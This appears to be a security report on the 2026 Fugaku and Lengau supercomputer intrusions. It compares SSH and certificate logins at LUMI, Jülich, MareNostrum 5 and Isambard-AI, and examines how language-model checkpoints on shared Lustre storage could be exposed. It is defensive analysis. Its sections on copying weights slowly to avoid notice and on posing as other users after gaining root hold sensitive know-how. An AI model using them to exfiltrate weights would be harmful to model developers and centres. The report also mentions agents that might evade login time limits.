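In its second report, on 20 November, RIKEN said the intruders had collected and moved 430 private keys from users' home directories, most or all of them for machines and services elsewhere, according to GameBusiness.jp's *「富岳」不正アクセス、他機関につながる秘密鍵430件に持ち出しの痕跡* (2026). Of these keys, 233 had no passphrase. The other 197 had one, but a thief can try to guess it on a private computer, where no server limits the number of attempts.

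More than half the keys were unprotected, six years after European centres blamed such keys for the spread of the 2020 intrusions. The share may be higher than among users' keys in general, because people often leave a key on a supercomputer for automatic transfers, which run when nobody is there to type a passphrase. RIKEN's first report also mentioned access keys for cloud services. The later breakdown lists only private keys, so it is unclear how many cloud keys the intruders took, if any.

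They tried some of the credentials on other systems. RIKEN has named none of these systems and has not said whether any attempt succeeded.

RIKEN disabled every key that opened Fugaku, but for keys that also opened machines elsewhere, it could only ask the owners to cancel them there. On the day the intrusion became public, Kyoto University decided to turn on multi-factor login so that a key from Fugaku would not be enough to enter its own supercomputer, according to a Nikkei Asia report summarised in Chinese by 凤凰网's *日本顶级超算“富岳”遭入侵，4597人信息或遭泄露* (2026). Some of the keys may also open systems at European centres. In June 2025, R-CCS and the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking signed a letter of intent to let more institutions in HANAMI, a project of European and Japanese research centres, use Fugaku (RIKEN R-CCS, 2025).

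The intruders also reached the records in the login system. RIKEN first listed the affected data as the names, e-mail addresses and user IDs of up to 4,222 Fugaku users, and the names and e-mail addresses of up to 375 Rikyu users. After searching its logs again, partly with AI, it added the Fugaku users' postal addresses, affiliations, telephone numbers, other attributes and the type of identity document each had shown. It found no sign that the documents themselves had leaked. RIKEN has seen no misuse of the personal data but is treating it as leaked.

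"Other attributes" could cover sensitive details. RIKEN R-CCS's 2020 rules on users' personal data, *スーパーコンピュータ「富岳」利用者及び HPCI-ID 保有者の個人に関するデータの取扱について*, list nationality and any military affiliation among the details the center collects to screen users. Even the basic list would help someone write a convincing e-mail to a model's training team, and RIKEN has warned users about messages sent in its name.

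### Why a patch would not have stopped the intruders

On 3 December, RIKEN said that the intruders had exploited a combination of several individual settings, not a software flaw, GameBusiness.jp reported. This corrected RIKEN's first report, which said that it was still investigating the method of entry but listed dealing with "the exploited software vulnerability" first among its planned measures.

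According to RIKEN, the weakness lay in how people had configured the software, not in faulty code that a patch could fix. RIKEN has not published the settings, but a hypothetical example shows how a combination of settings can create such a weakness. Suppose a status page needs figures from an internal server, so an administrator lets the web server connect to it. The internal server accepts requests from that address without a password, because only one trusted machine uses it. A third machine accepts commands from the internal server. Each choice has a reason, and different people may have made them. Together they create a path from the internet to the management network that would remain open even if every program were up to date.

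Vulnerability scans tend to miss this too, because they mostly check one machine at a time for known flaws and unexpected services. To find the path, a person, or increasingly an AI system, has to try to move from one machine to the next as an intruder would. A firm barrier between public servers and the management network also works, whatever the settings on either side.

RIKEN had at least planned to buy an update of Fugaku's "security-related systems (such as operating systems)", according to a notice of 30 April in JETRO's *Japanese Government Procurement* (2026). Whether the supplier had finished the work by November is not public, but given the corrected account, the update would probably have made no difference. The correction also distinguishes Fugaku from the 2020 cases, in which the intruders gained root access through a software flaw.

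### The government's warning of 5 November

Five days before the first recorded access, Japan's National Cybersecurity Office had told businesses to check what they exposed to the internet, according to a summary in 日本時事新聞. The office believed that attackers were searching public websites on a large scale for ways in, and thought it highly likely that they were using AI to study targets and break into them. It had confirmed intrusions through administration screens open to the internet and through functions that the owners had never intended outsiders to reach. It advised organisations to expose as little as possible. In its headline, the newspaper added that attackers may be combining individually low-risk weaknesses.

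That is close to what happened at Fugaku, although RIKEN has not said that the intruders used AI and nobody has publicly identified them. They may plausibly have used it, because few people would spend days testing how dozens of harmless-looking settings interact on a research institute's status page, but an AI agent can do this on thousands of sites. If they did, centres can no longer count on being too obscure or too tedious to attack.

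A senior education ministry official similarly told Nikkei Asia that Japan had been strengthening its defences for two or three years, but that threats had grown so much faster in recent months that adding to existing measures was no longer enough. Fugaku's running costs for the 2026 financial year are about ¥14 billion ($88 million), of which about ¥13 billion goes on electricity, utilities and other operations. RIKEN acknowledged that security accounts for comparatively little, according to 凤凰网.

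### RIKEN's 2021 security white paper

RIKEN R-CCS's public security white paper for users, *スーパーコンピュータ「富岳」セキュリティホワイトペーパー* (2021), describes Fugaku's defences, from guards and tsunami protection to patching. It makes the centre responsible for protecting the computer, storage, software and network, and users responsible for their own data, accounts and credentials.

| Practice described in July 2021 | November 2026 |
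|---|---|
| Internet-facing servers and Fugaku's own network are separate segments | The intruders crossed from a public page into the internal network |
| The firewall refuses incoming traffic except to services that have passed a security audit | The way in was a service open to the public |
| Staff scan regularly for flaws and install urgent patches quickly | The intruders used settings, not a flaw |
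| Staff check important logs every day | The first sign came about two days after entry |
| The firewall allows almost all outgoing traffic | The intruders took keys out |
| RIKEN neither encrypts nor backs up users' stored data | The intruders may have reached research files |

RIKEN wrote in the white paper that its office network and Fugaku's network were completely separate and could not communicate. It did not say this about the public servers and Fugaku's network. It also did not list a management network, which NIST's guide treats as a separate zone. RIKEN now plans to separate public services from the management network before it decides when to reopen, which suggests that it had not properly separated them before. After the first report, Katsunari Yoshioka of Yokohama National University asked whether RIKEN had effectively separated critical internal systems from those open to the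 internet.

The rule on outgoing traffic matters more for weights than for private keys. A key is so small that it could get past almost any restriction, but a limit on outgoing data could at least slow down someone copying weights. Under the 2021 rules, the firewall would have allowed the weights to be copied out.

Two years later R-CCS answered a standard questionnaire for Japanese universities, RIKEN R-CCS's *HPC用チェックリスト* (2023). It reported that it had no multi-factor login, which RAND expects even at SL1, though it was considering one-time codes. It had its operating systems and middleware checked for weaknesses once a year and after updates, but did not have its applications tested. It did not use a web application firewall, a filter that blocks suspicious requests to a website, saying it offered no content or systems that such a filter would protect. It also gave the address of the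 public status page.

These answers date from November 2023, and RIKEN may have changed any of them since. Multi-factor login for users would not have kept out someone who came in through the status page. A filter might not have either, if each request looked normal. A test in which specialists tried to reach other systems through the status page would have had the best chance of exposing the problem, if they were allowed to continue into the internal network.

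The division of responsibility also looks different after the intrusion. Under the 2021 rules, users were responsible for their own keys, 430 in all, and the owners of the 233 unprotected ones had been careless. But the intruders could collect the keys because the centre had lost control of its own servers.

### What the intruders may have reached

RIKEN says the intruders may have taken users' research files. It also said, in both its first report and its December account, that it had not confirmed any concrete fact showing that research results had left the machine. As in 2020, the absence of traces is only weak evidence that nothing was taken.

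It is also unclear how much storage the intruders could see. In its first report, RIKEN mentioned files in home directories. A checkpoint is usually too big for a home directory, so a team would normally keep it in its project's larger storage area. RIKEN has not said whether the intruders reached that area. If the stolen administrator key worked on servers with access to it, file permissions would not have stopped them, and the files were not encrypted unless the team had encrypted them itself.

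Accounts differ slightly on what may have leaked from Rikyu. Jiji wrote that research data stored by users of both machines may have leaked, but 日本時事新聞 lists only names and e-mail addresses for Rikyu's users. The Japanese article is more detailed and probably more accurate. According to the same article, RIKEN did not say in its first report whether Rikyu itself had stopped.

No one has reported that the intruders touched a language model. A team with unreleased checkpoints on Fugaku would still have had to assume that they had been copied. The intruders had access for up to four days, and R-CCS gives the speed of Fugaku's main link to Japan's academic network as 100 gigabits per second, so they had ample time to copy a model the size of TildeOpen. If they did copy a model's weights, the team could not cancel and reissue them as it could a key.

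The team can at least check the checkpoint's integrity if it moved a copy or a fingerprint of it off the machine before 10 November. Without such a record, the centre cannot help, because RIKEN keeps no backups of users' data. The team would have to repeat the training from the last checkpoint it trusts, or accept a model that someone may have altered.

RIKEN blocked outside access to Fugaku on 14 November, so a team with its only copy there could not continue training or retrieve the files to examine them.

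### Lengau

The intrusion at Lengau, at the end of May 2026, had a more familiar cause. Lengau dates from 2016, has more than 32,000 processor cores, and belongs to South Africa's Centre for High Performance Computing, part of the Council for Scientific and Industrial Research (CSIR). Blade Nzimande, the science minister, explained the breach publicly in a written reply to Thembinkosi Mjadu, a member of parliament who had asked about the technical and governance failures behind it. This account follows *Cause of breach on SA's supercomputer revealed* (Mzekandaba, 2026).

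Nzimande blamed "vulnerabilities associated with the legacy high-performance computing system". Some components were ageing or technically constrained, and the original vendors no longer fully supported others. The intruders gained access to parts of the system and installed cryptocurrency-mining software. Nzimande said the intrusion did not spread to the rest of the national research computing infrastructure.

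There was nothing to patch at Fugaku. Lengau's operators may have known exactly what needed patching but been unable to get a patch, because vendors usually stop fixing products they no longer support. Operators can then replace the equipment or isolate it, but public centres often run machines for many years before they can afford to replace them. Bath's cluster was in much the same position in 2020.

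In his reply, as Mzekandaba reports it, Nzimande did not say whether the intruders read or changed research data. The mining suggests that they wanted computing power, but the access they used for it might also have let them read files. Nzimande described the specialists who helped with the forensic work as independent, but they came from another part of the CSIR, the organisation responsible for the centre. The CSIR is also having the new measures checked through what Nzimande called independent assurance.

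The measures include tighter control of administrator accounts, better separation of networks, and monitoring for abnormal computing loads and suspicious logins. Monitoring computing loads is well suited to catching miners, who have to keep processors busy to earn anything. A thief copying a checkpoint would use very little computing power, so the centre would have to watch its outgoing traffic to notice.

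## Logging in to LUMI, MareNostrum 5, Jülich and Isambard-AI

In 2020, intruders used stolen SSH keys to move from one European centre to the next, and in 2026 intruders collected 430 SSH keys at Fugaku. How much harm a stolen key can do depends on the machine. On LUMI, an ordinary key works from anywhere until someone removes it. Jülich accepts a key only from internet addresses that the key's owner has listed. Isambard-AI, a machine in Bristol, UK, with 5,448 Nvidia GPUs, requires a certificate as well as a key, and the certificate expires after 12 hours.

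Ordinary SSH keys don't expire. According to NHR@KIT, the supercomputing centre in Karlsruhe, many people use the same key for years and lose track of how many machines it opens. An SSH certificate adds a time limit. A certificate authority, a server that the centre trusts, signs the user's public key together with an expiry time and the names of the accounts it may open. To log in, the user needs both the private key and a still-valid certificate.

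### LUMI

A LUMI user's employer normally confirms their identity, an arrangement known as federated login. LUMI uses MyAccessID for this, a service that belongs to GÉANT, the joint organisation of Europe's national research networks. The user picks their university from a list and logs in on its usual page, so LUMI never handles the university password. MyAccessID then confirms the login and attaches an identifier that stays the same for that person.

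MyAccessID draws on eduGAIN, a network of more than 80 federations with over 8,000 identity providers and services. *Federated Single Sign-On and Zero Trust Co-design for AI and HPC* (Alam, Woods and colleagues, 2024), written by the designers of Isambard-AI's login system, criticises eduGAIN for giving computing centres little control over how carefully each institution checks identities. How reliably LUMI can identify a user therefore depends on how carefully the user's university checked their identity.

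The person also needs a project. According to a draft of LUMI's access guide, a resource allocator, which hands out computing time, creates the project and invites the lead researcher, who then invites the other members. The countries that share LUMI set their own access policies. Puhuri, the system for managing projects and their members, covers every country's national projects except Finland's, which go through CSC's own portal. It also covers projects that received EuroHPC time before 15 April 2026, which would include Tilde's. This invitation system leaves the decision to people who know the applicant. CSC would struggle to judge whether a doctoral student in Riga belongs to a project, but it also can't easily notice when a busy project lead invites the wrong person.

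Users cannot log in to LUMI from a terminal with a password. In an ordinary project, the user adds a public key to their MyAccessID profile, and the system copies it to LUMI, which takes one to two hours according to Puhuri's *Adding SSH key to MyAccessID profile*. *Exercises 1* explains that LUMI ignores any key that a user places directly in their own folder on the machine. This stops an intruder from leaving a second key there and using it to return after the owner has replaced the stolen one. On NEMO, the Freiburg cluster where the 2020 intrusions may have begun, a faulty setting let such keys work until the operators fixed it in January 2026, according to NEMO's *SSH Configuration Issue Fixed* (2026).

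LUMI's *SSH authentication* sets no expiry date for an ordinary key and describes no second factor, so logging in this way falls short of RAND's SL1. CSC is stricter on Roihu, its Finnish national machine, where every user needs a certificate that lasts 24 hours (*Setting up SSH keys*). LUMI's operators evidently have access to the technology, and the harder part is probably moving projects from so many countries to it.

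The draft access guide explains how people join a project but not how they leave. When a university closes a former student's account, the student can no longer use it to log in to MyAccessID. But LUMI already has the student's public key, and an ordinary SSH login does not involve the university. Unless the project lead or someone further up also removes the student, the key may still work.

### The EuroHPC platform and MareNostrum 5

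EuroHPC's newer projects use the EuroHPC Federation Platform, a single point of access to its supercomputers. The platform also relies on MyAccessID, but with stricter identity checks and support for national electronic identity cards, according to Lanzanova (2026). The cards help people without a university login, such as employees of companies like Tilde. IT4Innovations, the Czech national centre, tells users they must verify their identity with a passport. LUMI's draft guide lists passport checks as currently unavailable for people who register through Puhuri, so the two routes may differ.

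The platform replaces registered keys with short-lived certificates. For terminal access, the user first proves their identity with two factors on their own device, according to GÉANT. The certificate authority then checks that the user has the right to log in and issues the certificate. Lanzanova gives no exact lifetime, but lifetimes at other centres suggest a likely range. CINECA, which runs Leonardo, issues certificates valid for 12 hours after the user enters a one-time code, according to its *Access to the Systems*. Keys at CSCS last one day by default.

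MareNostrum 5 in Barcelona is also a EuroHPC machine, and Lanzanova describes the certificates as the way to access EuroHPC's systems directly. For a project that reaches MareNostrum 5 through the platform, MyAccessID verifies each member's identity, EuroHPC awards the computing time, the lead researcher invites the members, and they use a short-lived certificate to connect to the login node. A member who leaves should lose access when their current certificate expires, provided someone has ended their membership or their identity provider has closed their account.

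Spanish national projects and the Barcelona centre's own staff do not have to use the platform, and its rules do not determine which credentials they use. A team that wants to keep unreleased checkpoints at the centre should ask it whether anyone can still log in with only a password or key.

### Jülich

Jülich manages accounts through its own portal, JuDoor. In *Accessing the machines, intro*, Jülich staff members Strube and Khalfaoui-Hassani (2025) take course participants through the steps for JURECA, one of the machines Jülich shut down in 2020. Participants join the course's project through a link, sign the usage agreements and register a public key. Presumably the project's lead approves each request. The course does not cover how Jülich checks a newcomer's identity.

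Each key has a list of addresses from which it can be used to log in. In the course's example, the user looks up their current internet address and allows all 65,536 addresses that share its first half. This wide range is convenient because internet providers often change a customer's address. The example also allows a block of internal addresses, which nobody can use across the public internet, so that users can connect from a login node to the compute node running their job, a connection that LUMI forbids.

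How much protection this gives depends on the size of the range. Some universities have blocks of about this size, so a key that a student registers from the office may work from every computer on campus, including the university's own cluster. Intruders found keys on such clusters in 2020. A narrower range would be safer but would lock the student out more often.

JuDoor also offers a second factor, a code that an app on the user's phone renews every 30 seconds. Users can turn it on and off themselves, according to NFDI-Jupyter's *2-Factor authentication*, a guide to a German service for running programs in a web browser. The code protects web logins, while the SSH steps in the course require only the key and a permitted address. The code should still stop someone who has only the student's password from opening JuDoor and registering a new key.

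Strube and Khalfaoui-Hassani mention no expiry date, so when a member leaves, somebody probably has to remember to remove them. JUPITER, Jülich's newest machine and a likelier choice for training a large language model, may have stricter rules than JURECA.

### Isambard-AI

Isambard-AI also uses MyAccessID, but it checks with the user's university again whenever the user needs a new certificate. Project leads invite their own members. According to *Setup*, by the Bristol Centre for Supercomputing (BriCS), which runs the machine, BriCS approves most additions automatically and reviews a few by hand, normally within 72 hours. Staff of the UK's AI Security Institute log in through their employer. People whose institution has no suitable login get an account from what BriCS calls an identity provider of last resort.

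To log in to Isambard-AI, the user runs a program called Clifton on their laptop. It opens a web page where the user logs in with their university account. BriCS's portal looks up the user's active projects, and the certificate authority signs the user's public key for those projects. The certificate lasts 12 hours, according to BriCS's *Log in (SSH and Clifton)*. The laptop then connects through a jump host, a computer that only passes SSH connections on to the login nodes. Each user has a separate Linux account for every project.

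Alam and colleagues built the network around NIST's zones. The web pages for logging in and managing projects run in a public cloud, away from the supercomputer. The only other part reachable from the internet is the jump host, through a single open port. Administrators use separate accounts with hardware security keys and a separate private network that no other zone can reach directly. No administrator has root access everywhere.

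Another zone collects the logs, and an outside company, NCC Group, watches for threats around the clock. People outside the Isambard team can cut off a suspicious user, or all users, without waiting for the team to act.

This is the designers' own account of the machine's first phase, which had 168 GPUs, and it was written before the independent security assessment they were planning. They acknowledge that the separate zones can confuse people and will be harder to manage as services and users increase.

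People who leave their university lose access to Isambard-AI sooner than they would to LUMI through its ordinary route. Once the university closes their account, they cannot use it to get another certificate, and a project lead can remove them earlier. BriCS's *Frequently Asked Questions* requires anyone who leaves their institution to leave the service too, because the institution accepts liability for its users. When a project ends, its members have 30 days to copy their data back.

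### A laptop stolen on a Friday

Suppose a doctoral student working on a language model has access to all of these machines. The student obtains an Isambard-AI certificate at 9:00 on Friday, and someone steals the student's laptop at 18:00. The private key on it has no passphrase, and the thief can read the disk. The student reports the theft at 9:00 on Monday, 63 hours later.

| Login route | What the thief needs besides the key | Time for new logins | Source |
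|---|---|---|---|
| LUMI, ordinary project | Nothing | 63 hours, plus the time it takes to remove the key | LUMI |
| LUMI or MareNostrum 5, through the EuroHPC platform | A certificate that is still valid | The rest of the certificate's life | Lanzanova |
| JURECA at Jülich | A connection from a listed address | 63 hours, plus the time it takes to remove the key | Strube and Khalfaoui-Hassani |
| Isambard-AI | Friday's certificate, which is in the same folder as the key | 3 hours | BriCS |

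Wherever the login succeeds, the thief can do whatever the student can, including submitting jobs and reading and changing the project's shared files, such as checkpoints. The thief doesn't get root access unless they also know of a flaw in the system. Isambard-AI's separate project accounts add little protection, because one certificate opens the student's accounts in all active projects.

Three hours is enough for a thief who knows what to look for to copy a model or tamper with its training. Copying TildeOpen's 60 gigabytes of weights over a 100-megabit home connection would take about 80 minutes, and changing a training script takes a minute or two. Certificates protect far better against slower thieves. Someone who buys the laptop on Sunday and looks through the disk will find an expired certificate, and an intruder who collects hundreds of keys and tries them weeks later will find that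 their certificates have expired too.

At Jülich, whether the address restriction stops a thief depends on where the thief is. A stranger in another country will probably have an address outside the permitted list, but someone in the same town with the same internet provider, or a colleague on the campus network, might happen to have one inside it.

Even after the key is removed, the thief may still be able to obtain another certificate or register a new key if the laptop's browser is logged in to the university and the university does not ask for a second factor again. The student should therefore call the university as well as the computing centres. Staff also need to end open sessions and cancel queued jobs, because a job the thief submitted on Friday evening could start on Saturday and, at Isambard-AI or Jülich, run for up to 24 hours. The team then has to compare its checkpoints and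 scripts with copies from before the theft.

### Objections from users and operators

The most serious complaint is still that automated programs cannot enter a code. The University of Manitoba's *Using Multi-Factor Authentication (MFA) on Grex* asks people who depend on unattended connections to contact support before enrolling. Karlsruhe still offers the keys it introduced after 2020, which can each run only one command and, according to NHR@KIT's *SSH Keys*, work from only one address.

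BriCS is stricter. It bans sessions that keep running on a login node after the user disconnects, since they would continue after the certificate expires, and it closes shells after 24 hours without input. Its terms forbid any attempt to get around the certificates' time limit, "including by AI agents". Mentioning agents is sensible because a user who leaves one working overnight may not notice how it stays connected.

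The login rules need not delay training, because the scheduler starts jobs whether or not anyone is logged in. A run as long as TildeOpen's, about 80 days, would need at least 80 jobs on Isambard-AI, each resuming from the last checkpoint, and a script can queue them in advance. Copying checkpoints to another site automatically is harder, because a person has to renew the certificate every 12 hours. But this also means that nobody has to leave a permanent key to the checkpoints on a server elsewhere.

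Some work needs a program that runs continuously. *Placing the Control Plane* (Wright, Day and colleagues, 2026) describes training one model across three British supercomputers without moving any site's data. The coordinating server had to stay reachable throughout, which a 24-hour job cannot guarantee, and Isambard-AI's rules bar long-running services from the login nodes, so the researchers put the server in a public cloud. For programs that must stay close to the data, they propose a permanent service run by the centre. This seems better than a stricter ban, since users who have no permitted way to do their work are likely to look for ways around the rules.

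BriCS does not support MobaXterm, a Windows program for SSH, and warns that many users still have trouble with it after following the instructions correctly. Alam and colleagues report that 45 trainees at a workshop logged in through the browser at once, and that most liked the experience, though some who knew only traditional clusters did not. A central certificate service can also fail, and BriCS's *Archived issues* records a fault that left some users unable to get a certificate. The service is also an attractive target, because anyone who took control of it could sign certificates for other people's accounts.

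Hardware keys avoid part of the inconvenience. The private key never leaves a small device, which the user has to touch at each login, so a thief who takes only the laptop cannot use the key. The Baden-Württemberg network, bwHPC, lets users keep a hardware key for 720 days, compared with 180 days for an ordinary key, and does not require them to enter a password and code first. Automated work, such as an overnight script, still needs another solution because nobody is there to touch the device.

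Centres have tightened login security at very different speeds. Aachen made multi-factor login mandatory only in January 2024, citing the 2020 attacks (RWTH Aachen IT Center, *Cluster security*, 2024). Centres also disagree about whether users should log in with passwords or SSH keys. LUMI bans passwords, while LRZ's *ssh* recommends them to most users and strongly discourages keys because attackers steal them.

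### What stronger login cannot stop

A certificate or code protects only the login itself. After that, malicious software on the student's laptop, or an intruder with root on the login node, can act through the connection the student has already opened. Agent forwarding, which the Swedish centre NSC recommended in 2020, creates the same risk, so the University of Erlangen's *HPC Café SSH* (2024) advises against it altogether. A jump host like Isambard-AI's is safer because the laptop completes each login itself.

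A better login does not stop an intruder who comes in another way, such as through the status page at Fugaku. Isambard-AI's separate networks help defend against this, but some web services still have to reach the machine. For example, users can run programs from a browser through a tunnel that starts inside the computing zone and admits only people with a valid token. An error in such a service could let someone past the SSH checks. Encryption might limit the damage, but Alam and colleagues write that supercomputing centres do not yet use it widely on fast networks and parallel file systems.

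Insiders pass every check because they are who they say they are. A speaker in FOSDEM's *EuroHPC FP* (2025), a talk on the Federation Platform, described a supercomputer's normal state as "3,000 untrusted users with shell access". Most of them don't need access to a particular model, and the file system has to keep them out. The model's own team, however, needs to read the checkpoints to do its work. If a member copies the weights to a private server, the centre sees an authorised user transferring a large file.

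## Model checkpoints on LUMI's shared file system

File permissions determine which checkpoints a logged-in user can open on LUMI. By default, a project's members can read its checkpoints and probably change them, while other users can do neither. But these permissions may not stop an intruder who gains root on a single node, because the servers of Lustre, LUMI's main file system, by default accept whatever user identity a node reports.

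### Where a training team keeps its files

LUMI's compute nodes have no disks of their own, according to Vitali's *An overview on storage systems*, a talk from CSC. A job therefore has to write its checkpoints to shared storage, which comes in five kinds. The sizes below are from LUMI's storage guide. The last column assumes a model with 70 billion parameters, whose full checkpoint is about 980 GB.

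| Storage | Intended use | Who can read it by default | Default size | Full checkpoints that fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home | One user's settings and personal files | Probably only that user | 20 GB | None |
| Project | The project's software and shared files | Project members | 50 GB | None |
| Scratch | Input, output and checkpoints | Project members | 50 TB | About 50 |
| Flash | Temporary files that need high speed | Project members | 2 TB | 2 |
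| LUMI-O (object storage) | Backups and sharing | Project members | 150 TB | About 150 |

Checkpoints therefore normally go to scratch. LUMI backs up none of this storage and deletes a project's data 90 days after the project ends, so the team has to copy whatever it wants to keep.

### Who can open a checkpoint

Every file on a Linux system has an owner, a group and three sets of permissions, which apply to the owner, the group's members and everybody else. Each set controls reading, writing and executing. For a folder, "executing" means passing through it to reach what is inside. A user needs execute permission on every folder above a file, so closing one folder at the top protects everything below it.

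Each LUMI project has its own Linux group, according to the training notes *Getting Access to LUMI*. CSC's *How do the project and scratch file permissions work?* describes the use of such groups on the centre's Finnish national machines, where an administrator account owns the project's top folder, the group can read and write, and nobody else has access. New files automatically belong to the project's group. LUMI probably works the same way, since CSC runs it too. PDC, the Stockholm centre that runs Dardel, also restricts project folders to members.

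This arrangement suits a team that works together, but it gives people more access than they need. A student who joins only to test the model can usually also overwrite its checkpoints. Making a finished checkpoint read-only helps against accidents, but a determined member can still replace it, because anyone who can write to a folder can normally delete a read-only file there and add another with the same name. A team could instead keep its finished checkpoints in a second project with only two or three members.

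Access control lists allow finer control by granting named users or groups access to a particular file or folder. Lustre supports them by default. Caltech's *Sharing Files and Access Control (ACLs)* recommends them over opening a folder to every account on the cluster. They can also grant too much access, and NCSA's *File and Directory Access Control List (ACL)* bars the American centre's users from changing the lists on their top-level folders.

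None of these settings keeps out the centre's administrators. *Who can access my files?*, from Sweden's NSC, says that some NSC staff can access all of users' data but are allowed to do so only on request. CSC's administrators presumably have similar powers.

### Common mistakes

When a colleague gets a "permission denied" message, the quickest fix is to open the file to everyone. This does little harm inside a project folder whose top level is closed to outsiders, but elsewhere it can expose the model. LUMI suggests using the temporary storage on its login nodes for tasks such as packing archives, and other users work on the same nodes. If a developer packs a checkpoint there and leaves it readable by everyone, anyone logged in to that node can copy it. If the folder is also writable by everyone, others can delete its contents by accident or on purpose, as NASA's *User Directory Permissions*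 warns. On Isambard, the British service that includes Isambard-AI, each project has a second folder that every user can read, according to Isambard's *Storage spaces*, so a developer can expose a checkpoint just by copying it to the wrong folder.

People who leave a team also tend to remain in its project group. LUMI closes accounts that belong to no project, but many accounts belong to several, partly because people join a project when they take a training course. A former team member who belongs to another project can therefore keep reading the checkpoints until someone removes that person from the old group.

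LUMI-O needs particular care because it is open to the internet and has its own access keys. Someone who steals a key can use it without logging in to LUMI. The commands for private and public uploads in LUMI's *Managing data* differ by one word. Anyone can download a public file from an address made up of the project number, the bucket name and the file name (a bucket is the container that holds the file).

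LUMI's *Sharing access to data* warns that making a bucket private again does not cancel permissions the team has granted to other projects. A team can also create a temporary link that lets anybody who has it open a private file until the link expires.

Another mistake is leaving an upload token in a script. Developers use these tokens, which are passwords for programs, to send models to sites such as Hugging Face. Storing one in the script lets an overnight job upload unattended. But the script often sits in the project's shared folder, and a colleague who shares it with another team also shares the token. Anyone who has a token with write access could replace the published model.

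Typing the token into a command is not much better, since other users on the same node may be able to see the command. MIT Lincoln Laboratory's supercomputing centre hides each user's processes from other users. According to *HPC with Enhanced User Separation*, this setting was already protecting the centre from CVE-2020-27746, a flaw in Slurm, when the flaw became public.

### How often permissions expose data

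Singh, Liu and Ahamad (2006), in *Privacy Analysis for Data Sharing in \*nix Systems*, measured such errors at two computer science graduate schools, where users should have known how permissions work. Most users let others pass through their home folders but not list the contents, assuming that nobody could open a subfolder without being told its name. The researchers wrote a program that tried likely names, names from other people's folders, and names from users' readable command histories.

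| | First school | Second school |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 836 | 768 |
| Users with pass-through home folders | 573 | 593 |
| Of these, users whose data the program could read | 462 | 380 |
| Data it could read in their folders | 82 GB | 25 GB |

Readable command histories alone led the program to 35 GB of the data at the first school and 14 GB at the second, and it exploited no software flaw.

The result was very different at the Texas Advanced Computing Center, where only the owner could open a new folder by default. *A distributed file system for a wide-area high performance computing infrastructure* (2010) examined the scratch folders of 1,964 users there and found that only one had given a group permission to read and write. The study was about how often scientists share files and did not look for leaks, but it suggests that nearly everybody keeps a strict default.

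Both studies are old, and neither covers a machine where whole teams share folders, as they do on LUMI. The difference between them still supports MIT Lincoln Laboratory's decision to take the choice away from users. Its staff changed the Linux kernel so that ordinary users cannot open files to everybody, and adapted Lustre to respect the change. Users can share files only through approved project groups, and a project leader or other data steward approves each member. Administrators own the top level of each home folder, so users cannot open their home folders to others. These measures barely reduce computing speed, but support staff need a special tool to publish a dataset or AI model for all users.

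### Copying a model with 70 billion parameters

The weights of a 70-billion-parameter model take up 140 GB at 16 bits (2 bytes) each. A full checkpoint is often 980 GB because it stores 14 bytes per parameter: 2 for the weight, 4 for a more precise copy of it, and 4 for each of the optimizer's two running averages. A thief who only wants to run the model needs only the weights, and can round them to 4 bits each with some loss of quality.

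| What the thief copies | Size | At 10 Gbit/s | At 1 Gbit/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights rounded to 4 bits | 35 GB | 28 seconds | Nearly 5 minutes |
| Weights at 16 bits | 140 GB | 112 seconds | 19 minutes |
| Full checkpoint | 980 GB | 13 minutes | 2 hours 11 minutes |

A centre would probably not notice the theft from the amount of data alone, because the weights would fill less than 0.3% of a project's default scratch space. Large outgoing transfers are normal, since LUMI tells its users to keep copies elsewhere. Reading the files would not stand out, because a job does the same whenever it resumes from a checkpoint. Vitali also reports that average traffic on LUMI's Lustre systems is well below their limits, so the copying would probably not slow down other users.

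Watching individual accounts would work better. A centre could investigate when an account suddenly sends 140 GB to an unfamiliar address, or when someone opens another team's checkpoints. Lustre can record who opens which files (Lustre Wiki, *Setting up Lustre Security*). Since version 2.17, it can also total each tenant's traffic (The Lustre Collective, *Practical Multi-Tenancy for HPC/Cloud in 2026*, 2026).

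These records are less useful if the thief has a team member's account, because team members have good reasons to read and copy checkpoints. The thief can also copy the checkpoints slowly. At 10 Mbit/s, which would hardly be noticeable on a busy network, copying the 140 GB would take 31 hours, and a run like TildeOpen's lasts about 80 days.

None of the centres that intruders entered in 2020 or 2026 has reported a stolen language model. But the 2020 cases are a poor guide to the present risk, because academic machines then held few language models worth stealing.

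### Why root on one node can expose every project

A program that opens a file on Lustre runs on a login node or compute node, called a client, while the file is stored on Lustre's servers. The client sends the user ID and group ID with the request, and the server compares them with the file's permissions. By default, the server does not check whether the IDs are genuine. Degremont (2023), in the NVIDIA talk *Cross-Realm Lustre Kerberos on Large GPU clusters*, therefore warns that anybody who becomes root on a client can access all the data.

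An intruder with root can exploit this in two ways. They can send requests as root, which lets them read, change or delete any file unless there is further protection. Or they can switch to the account of someone on the training team, which makes their requests look the same to the server as the team's own.

Operators can change these defaults. LUMI's storage guide mentions none of the protections below, but CSC may well use some of them, since centres have little reason to publish all their security settings.

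### Restricting what each node can do

The simplest protection is root squash, which makes the server treat requests from root as coming from a user with almost no rights. This stops the intruder's first method but not the second.

It can also make jobs fail. When Roth (2025), who administers a Lustre system, turned it on for the compute nodes, jobs failed whenever a user's folder was not readable by everyone. Roth suspected that part of Slurm ran as root on those nodes and could no longer enter the folders. Users could have fixed this by making their folders readable by everyone, but that would have left their data less safe than before.

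Node maps address both methods. The operator sorts clients into groups by network address, then specifies which part of the file system each group can see and which user IDs it can use. If the 192 nodes of a run like TildeOpen's had their own map, and all other maps excluded the team's folder, an intruder with root on any compute node outside the run could not reach the checkpoints, whichever user they posed as.

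This is hard to combine with a shared queue. The Lustre Collective points out that a client can belong to only one tenant, whereas an ordinary scheduler gives the same node to different projects in turn. The operator would have to reserve the nodes for the whole run, and other users could not use them when the team's jobs stopped. The team would also need its own login node, because an ordinary one needs access to every user's files.

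A node map based on addresses fails if a client can fake its address. Google offers Lustre as a cloud service, and Google Cloud's *IP-based access control* describes the service's address checks as "best effort" and not a security guarantee. Lustre can also require a secret key, which the operator installs on each tenant's clients. A client with a false address is then rejected because it has the wrong key.

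*Changing nodemap membership paradigms* (Buisson, 2025) proposes identifying clients by the key alone. Operators could then move a tenant to other nodes by installing its key there, without editing lists of addresses. This would suit a scheduler much better. The work was unfinished in 2025, and The Lustre Collective still listed weak tenant authentication as a problem in 2026. A key also identifies only the node, so an intruder with root on one of the team's nodes can still pose as any team member.

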